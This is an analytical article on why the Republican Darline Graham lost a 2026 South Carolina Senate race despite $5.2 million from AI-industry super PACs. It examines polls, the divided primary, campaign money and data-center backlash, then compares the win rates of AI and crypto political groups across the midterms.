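An earlier poll suggests that Republicans had trouble in this race before Graham entered it. On July 16 and 17, days before she became a candidate, the Democratic firm Public Policy Polling asked 577 voters about Andrews and eight possible Republican opponents. Former congressman Trey Gowdy led Andrews by 3 points, Ralph Norman led her by 1, and the other six trailed her by 1 to 6. In the same poll, Wilson led Johnson by 8, and an unnamed "generic" Republican led Andrews by 8.

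A gap between the two races existed before most voters knew anything about Darline Graham. Her brother had not been safe either, leading Andrews by only 48 to 45 in a June poll by another Democratic firm.

These polls had a Democratic slant, and Andrews's campaign apparently paid for the July one. Many Republicans were still undecided in July and might have eventually backed a stronger nominee. But if the polls were even roughly right, some of the 9-point gap was due to Andrews's strength and would have remained with another Republican nominee.

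### The divided Republican primary

Almost half of the voters in the August runoff voted for Norman. If about a quarter of his 175,412 voters switched to Andrews in November, that alone would account for the votes that decided the election.

There is little sign that so many did. Norman's supporters mostly wanted a more reliable conservative, so Andrews was an unlikely choice for them. In the exit poll, she won 71 percent of moderates but only 15 percent of conservatives. She won white college graduates by 53 to 44 and lost white voters without a degree by 67 to 32. The Republicans who crossed over were probably more often moderates than supporters of the House Freedom Caucus.

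Graham did about 7 points worse than Wilson in Norman's own congressional district, compared with 9 points statewide. This also suggests that angry Norman voters were not the main cause. If they had been, the gap should have been larger than average where he was best known.

The contest could also have hurt Graham by giving Democrats criticisms to repeat, but this effect would be hard to separate from that of her inexperience itself.

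### Andrews's money and campaign

Andrews raised more than 12 times as much as Graham, and probably few Democratic candidates for state office had a budget close to hers. The money is therefore a plausible reason Andrews did better than Johnson. It let her introduce herself to voters over 17 months, while Graham had 11 weeks between her first stump speech and the start of early voting.

But money had not been enough in 2020, when the Democrat Jaime Harrison raised more than $100 million to run against Lindsey Graham and lost by 10 points. Andrews's financial advantage probably helped her most before September, while outside groups had not yet begun to offset it and she could build a favorable reputation with little opposition.

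She aimed part of that effort at Republicans. The Washington Post described this outreach as carefully planned and considered it central to her win. Former Republican governor David Beasley and conservative columnist George Will endorsed her. These endorsements may have moved few votes directly, but they made it easier for Republicans to take the unusual step of voting for her.

The effects of this outreach and Graham's weakness are hard to separate because each strengthened the other. A moderate Republican needed a reason to leave Graham and also had to find Andrews acceptable.

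### Data centers

No exit poll or public survey appears to have asked South Carolina voters whether AI or data centers affected their Senate vote. The Patinkin questionnaire had more than 30 questions, covering compassion, taxes, voter ID and an act of violence at a Trump rally, but none about AI or data centers. The New York Times found that voters' main concerns were the cost of living, the economy, foreign wars and the candidates' experience.

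Data centers could still have mattered as part of the cost of living. A voter who told a pollster she cared about prices might have been thinking of her electricity bill, and the existing polls can't separate that concern from concern about other prices.

Some voters did care about AI. Preston Stegall, who works in a creative profession, told WSOC-TV in Rock Hill that he was "avidly opposed to AI and data centers" and that this concern drove him to the polls. He was worried about what AI could do to his work, which neither candidate had said much about. His account shows that the issue could motivate someone to vote, but not that it changed anyone's choice of candidate. A person with his views may have supported Democrats already.

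The governor's race is a reason to doubt that data centers were the main cause. The state and its counties handle most zoning, tax incentives and utility regulation, so residents angry about data centers had at least as much reason to vote on the issue for governor as for senator. Yet Wilson, a Republican, won the governor's race. This argument is weaker because Graham, unlike Wilson, had become identified with the industry through a nickname and millions of dollars in outside support, so voters may have punished her more for that association than for the policy.

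The election was so close that data centers could have decided it without being a major issue. It would have been enough for one voter in 44 to choose Andrews over Graham because of them. Graham's inexperience, Trump's rallies and Andrews's advertising could also have been decisive with an effect that small. Several of these factors could each have been necessary for the result, so data centers and Graham's inexperience could both have lost her the seat.

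### A test by district

If local anger about data centers hurt Graham in particular, she should have fallen further behind Wilson in places with large projects. The results by congressional district allow a rough test. The last column of this table shows the difference between the two Republicans' margins.

| District | Main area | Wilson's margin | Graham's margin | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
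| 1st | Coast around Charleston | +4.4 | −6 | 10 |
| 2nd | Columbia suburbs and Aiken | −0.4 | −10 | 10 |
| 3rd | Western Upstate | +29.3 | +20 | 9 |
| 4th | Greenville and Spartanburg | +8.6 | −2 | 11 |
| 5th | York County and nearby counties | +7.1 | −0.3 | 7 |
| 6th | Parts of Columbia, Charleston and rural areas between | −35.7 | −42 | 6 |
| 7th | Myrtle Beach and the Pee Dee | +15.3 | +8 | 7 |
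| Statewide | | +4.5 | −4.5 | 9 |

The 4th district, which contains most of Spartanburg County, with its $2.8 billion computing center, had the largest gap in the state at about 11 points, as the theory predicts. But the 5th district also has a well-known project, the QTS development in York County, and its gap was only about 7 points, below the statewide figure.

The differences are also small, and most of the Senate percentages are rounded to whole numbers, so a gap could be off by about a point. This makes the 4th district hard to distinguish from the 1st and 2nd. The 4th also contains Greenville, which cast far more votes than Spartanburg County and has many of the suburban Republicans who might have left Graham for other reasons.

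Within the 4th district, Graham won Spartanburg County by 50.9 to 46.2 percent and lost Greenville County by 49.8 to 47.5. The difference reflects how Republican each county usually is more than anything about data centers, so a fair comparison is between her margin and Wilson's in the same county.

The counties that split their tickets are no better as evidence. Andrews won seven counties that Wilson also won, including York and Colleton, which both have disputed data center projects. But when one Republican does 9 points worse than another statewide, counties that Wilson won narrowly will tend to split whatever the reason for the gap. The seven also included Greenville, which has no comparably famous dispute.

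Precinct results near the building sites would be a better test, since most people in a county live far from any project. But they could reveal only local objections to things like noise and water use. Anger about power bills could have lowered Graham's margin statewide without creating a geographic pattern.

### Why one race can't measure the super PACs' effect

American Mission and Building the Future spent $5.2 million on Graham, and she lost, but the money may still have helped her. Measuring its effect would require knowing how the same election would have gone without the ads. She might have lost by 6 points, or by 3 because Andrews would have had less to attack.

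The closest thing to such a comparison is the polling before and after Building the Future's ads, which shows that Graham's lead did not grow while they ran. Trafalgar Group, a Republican firm, had her ahead by 3 points on October 16 to 18, just as the ads began, and by 2 at the end of the month. Rasmussen Reports had her ahead by 4 in early October and by 3 in the last week.

However, one-point changes are well within the polls' margins of error, and both firms missed the final result by more than 6 points. Trump held a rally for Graham during the same two weeks, and the campaigns and other groups were also advertising. The ads may have helped her while something else hurt her by the same amount.

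Voters still considered Andrews the more compassionate candidate, by 54 to 44, in the Patinkin poll, taken after Building the Future's ads about Graham's work for blind residents had been running for ten days. This is mildly discouraging for the super PAC, but nobody published results for the same question from before the ads, so the gap might have been wider in September.

Combining South Carolina with other races would not necessarily solve the problem, because political groups often spend more when a candidate they support is in trouble. American Mission's late spending on Graham fits that pattern. Across many contested races, this pattern can make heavy spending appear to cause defeats.

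A more convincing study would compare similar voters who saw different amounts of the advertising. York County, for example, is in the Charlotte television market, while Greenville and Spartanburg are in another. If the super PACs advertised heavily in one market and hardly at all in the other, any effect could show up as a difference in voting near the boundary between them. Researchers would need records of where and how often each ad ran, and would have to account for everyone else's ads.

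They would also have to count two opposing effects. The ads could win votes from people who saw them, and the spending could lose votes among people who heard about it from Andrews. Many voters could have changed their minds in each direction without changing Graham's total.

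## How the AI groups and their critics read the defeat

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in 2026, according to Tech Influence Watch figures that Stan reported two days after the election. Less than 7 percent of that went to the effort for Graham. Both networks did most of their spending in the primaries. Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end.

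Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". WIRED judged in its headline that the Leading the Future network hadn't really affected the midterms. These readings don't fit together well, because if the network's money made little difference anywhere, Graham's loss was more a waste of $5 million than a blow to the network's cause.

### How one record gives two win rates

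As in the primaries, a network's win rate depends heavily on how many safe seats it picks. The best-documented example is the crypto network Fairshake, whose spokesman told a newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the safe races from the close ones. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, or 56 percent. If it had put small sums into another 50 safe seats, its overall rate would have risen to about 95 percent without changing any result.

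The AI groups' record looks similar. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reviewed the competitive races that news outlets had called by the morning after the election. AI groups had spent money in nine of them. Their side lost six and won two, and they had spent on both sides of the ninth, in North Carolina. If AI money had backed the winner in all of the other 59 seats, its success rate would still be about 90 percent. The true rate is lower, since both networks also lost some primaries.

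On election night, White's *Election results* compared AI and crypto groups' primary spending on 88 seats with the primary results. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of the money went to the winning side because they spent heavily on the few primaries they lost. The largest AI loss was the $15 million Public First spent supporting Alex Bores.

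### AI money without the crypto money

Many post-election figures combine AI and crypto spending, and crypto accounts for most of it. In White's first tally, the two industries lost nine of 12 competitive races, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But crypto groups spent more than $64 million on Ohio's special Senate election alone, which Sherrod Brown won anyway. White attributed $170 million of the industries' $250 million total to crypto.

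The table below covers only AI money. It uses the amounts in White's first tally, except for Graham, for whom White then counted nearly $4.1 million and the tracker later showed $5.2 million. Three of the groups belong to neither big network:

- Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group. In Kansas it ran an ad that promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit".
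- Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger AI regulation.
- You Can Push Back is Chris Larsen's super PAC, which focuses mainly on AI regulation.

| Race | Group | Amount | Aim | November result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future network | $5.2 million | Elect Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Just over $1 million | Elect Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
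| Colorado 8th | You Can Push Back | $977,000 | Nominate Manny Rutinel (D) | Rutinel won |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First network | $960,000 | Nominate Rhett Marques (R) | Marques lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 | Reelect Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000 | Defeat Laurie Buckhout (R) | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th | Public First network | $600,000 | Defeat Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
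| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future | $509,000 | Nominate Laurie Buckhout (R) | Buckhout lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First network | $263,000 | Nominate Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $171,000 | Elect Ashley Hinson (R) | Hinson lost |
| Kansas Senate | AI groups, including Alliance for a Better Future | $81,000 | Elect Roger Marshall (R) | Marshall lost |

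These sums total about $11.2 million, of which $8.7 million supported candidates who lost in November. Support for Graham made up 60 percent of that $8.7 million. Without South Carolina, the AI groups would have spent about $3.5 million on losing candidates and $2.5 million on winners, which would have been a mediocre record but not a rout.

Some of the money spent on candidates who eventually lost went to earlier races that they won. Public First backed Marques in his primary and Leading the Future backed Buckhout in another, and both candidates won. American Mission spent part of its money for Graham on a runoff that she won.

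The groups that want stronger regulation did better than the others. They were on the winning side in Colorado, North Carolina and Nebraska and on the losing side only in Alabama. However, in two of the three states where they won, they had spent against Republicans or for a Democrat, which was an advantage that year. The AI groups' wins and losses can't be added together because the groups are not all on the same side. White noted that the other AI super PACs probably don't regard the Colorado result as a shared victory.

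### Was South Carolina the industry's biggest bet?

Stan called the spending on Graham the industry's biggest bet on a competitive general election race. That is correct, but dropping any of those qualifiers would make it false.

The New York primary that Bores lost attracted far more AI money, over four times what Leading the Future's network spent on Graham.

The AI groups spent far more on South Carolina than on any other competitive general election. The next-largest sum in the table is about $1 million for Rogers in Michigan. Sledge found that 5 percent of the money went to contested general elections. If that share held for the final $79 million, those elections received only about $4 million, and Graham's race probably accounted for most of it.

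It is less clear that the network meant to back a candidate in a competitive race. Graham was heavily favored when she won the runoff, and American Mission's early money may have been another safe choice that turned out badly. But by early October polls showed a close race, and the network increased its spending anyway, with the two super PACs spending roughly $4 million from then on.

Leading the Future's spending on Graham was also small for a group of its size. It equaled about 7 percent of what the group had raised, and the network finished the year with nearly four times as much cash as it had spent on her. Crypto groups, by contrast, put more than a third of their midterm money into Ohio.

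WIRED's statement that Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats needs a similar qualification. It is plainly true by number of races but can be only narrowly true by dollars, since Graham's race accounted for 40 to 50 percent of the general election money.

### The case for Leading the Future

Neither Leading the Future nor Building the Future appears to have publicly explained Graham's defeat. The best defense of their record is that their donors wanted votes in Congress for a national AI law, and a House member from a safe seat is cheap to support and has the same vote as one from a swing district. On this view, the money for safe seats was well spent if it made the winners more willing to listen, even with an expensive loss in South Carolina.

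The national climate also helps the network's case. Gioino (2026), in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*, described a night on which many kinds of wealthy backers lost. Elon Musk's pick lost in Texas, and the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. None of this requires a special explanation involving AI. (Big money didn't lose everything, though: California's proposed wealth tax was trailing.)

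Candidates in safe seats would have won without the help and know it, which weakens this defense. White accepts that such spending can reward loyalty, but argues that the crypto PACs got much of their leverage from lawmakers' fear of them, which losses reduce. The same should apply to AI groups that copied the crypto strategy. Before November, Leading the Future could point to a long list of primary winners. But even in June, Fortune (2026) judged that AI companies were getting very little in return for their spending across 35 elections.

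South Carolina is a poor test of whether lawmakers should fear the network, because its super PACs tried to make an unknown senator more popular and reported no spending against Andrews. The network's one big attack was on Bores, who lost. A member of Congress deciding whether to cross Leading the Future would probably learn more from his race.

### The case for a "crushing blow"

Public First's reading is strongest as a claim about consequences. Leading the Future wanted a Congress that would override state AI laws without adding much regulation. Instead, Democrats won control of Congress, as TIME reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Democrats can now decide which AI bills come to a vote and demand real safeguards in exchange for overriding state laws. This is a setback for the network whether or not AI contributed to the Democrats' victory.

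It is much weaker as a claim about why candidates lost. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. Party is a simpler explanation for the defeats of both Graham and Marques, whom Public First supported. If Graham lost because voters rejected light regulation, then by the same reasoning Marques lost because they rejected AI safeguards, which nobody seems to believe.

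Other critics went further than Public First. In *Statement*, Kleinman (2026) responded to the Senate results under the heading "The pro-human movement is winning", writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, from the magazine In These Times, argued that technology companies and their executives had given hundreds of millions of dollars to both parties and mostly lost.

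Saying the money "backfired" implies that candidates did worse because of it, which is a stronger claim than saying they lost. South Carolina is the most plausible example, since Andrews made the industry's support an issue, but the claim is unproven even there. In most of the other races in the table, the AI money was so small compared with what Senate campaigns cost that it probably had little effect.

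### The votes against data centers

The best evidence of a backlash comes from the ballot measures on data centers held the same day Graham lost. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 measures, according to Stan. These were direct votes on data centers rather than candidates, so neither a candidate's inexperience nor Trump's endorsement can explain the results.

The votes in these 41 places still don't measure national opinion. Such measures are most likely to reach the ballot where a project has already angered residents, so these places were probably more hostile to data centers than average. Voting against a data center is also easier than voting against your own party. A Republican could reject a data center and vote for a Republican senator on the same day, and many probably did.

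Chow nevertheless credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win key races. That goes beyond Axios's July finding that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. Both could be right, because opposition to data centers grew over the following months.

Some people who worry about AI also doubt that the election was about data centers. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and founder of the group Evitable, argued this in a November 19 commentary included in Fortune's *U.S. midterm elections* listing. He thinks voters want a pause on AI itself. If so, the industry couldn't win them back by lowering their power bills or moving its data centers elsewhere. But the results of a ballot measure on data centers don't show whether voters object to AI or just to the noise.

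Sledge's interviews suggest the networks had noticed the backlash before November. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group that studies money in politics, told him the companies had underestimated how much people despised the data center buildout. By this account, they stayed out of close general elections because their support had become a liability.

At least part of the retreat has a simpler explanation. Primaries have fewer voters and less competing advertising, so the same amount of money has more effect. A group with limited money might avoid close general elections even if every voter liked AI. Building the Future also entered a close race in October, which was the opposite of a retreat.

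### Altman's remark

A month before Graham lost the election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) treated this as an admission of failure. Leading the Future's network evidently disagreed, since Building the Future began its ads for Graham less than two weeks after that article.

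According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Politico interview, Altman said that pouring money into politics would not make the public feel better about AI and that many people in the industry weren't listening to outside concerns. He also said he no longer gave money to political candidates.

This standard differs from the donors'. A super PAC can fail to improve the industry's reputation and still get its bill passed, so Altman could be right about public opinion without showing that the donors had wasted their money. OpenAI also has an interest in distancing itself from Greg Brockman's gifts, and has stressed that it has given nothing to super PACs or candidates and has no employee-funded PAC. Still, it is unusual for the head of a leading AI company to say publicly that his industry's political spending isn't working, and Altman said so before the results made it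 easy to say.

Altman posted about the results the day after the election. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Makes Weird Tweet After Bruising Midterm Results*, thought Altman was struggling to make sense of them.

### Money for 2028

Neither network appears to have announced a plan or budget for the 2028 elections. Leading the Future's remaining $20 million would pay for nearly four efforts like the one for Graham, or more than two like the one against Bores. That is enough to stay in politics but well short of the $100 million it promised at its launch.

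Whether it can return to that level depends on a few donors. Brockman and his wife provided a third of what the lead committee had raised, and he has decided not to give again. According to Stan, he called the matter "so much of a distraction". If he sticks to that decision, the network will need to replace the couple or get more money from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. According to Huxiu's summary, Brockman publicly apologized after his donation caused an uproar inside the company, which makes him less likely to change his mind.

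Brockman's decision can't have been a reaction to South Carolina, since he had made it by October 1. If he stays out of the 2028 elections, the defeat will be at most one of several reasons.

### Andrews as senator-elect

Andrews does not appear to have announced any AI legislation since her victory or clarified whether she wants a national halt on data centers. She takes her seat in January 2027 as a member of the majority party, so she could at least expect a hearing for her proposals.

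A national moratorium would be very hard to pass because it would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of Trump, who has promoted AI throughout his term. Rules that make data centers pay for their own power are more realistic, since both parties have already voted for versions of them.

Andrews may matter more to the industry's donors on preemption. A bill to override state AI laws would also need 60 votes. Graham would probably have voted for it, but Andrews hasn't said under what conditions she would.
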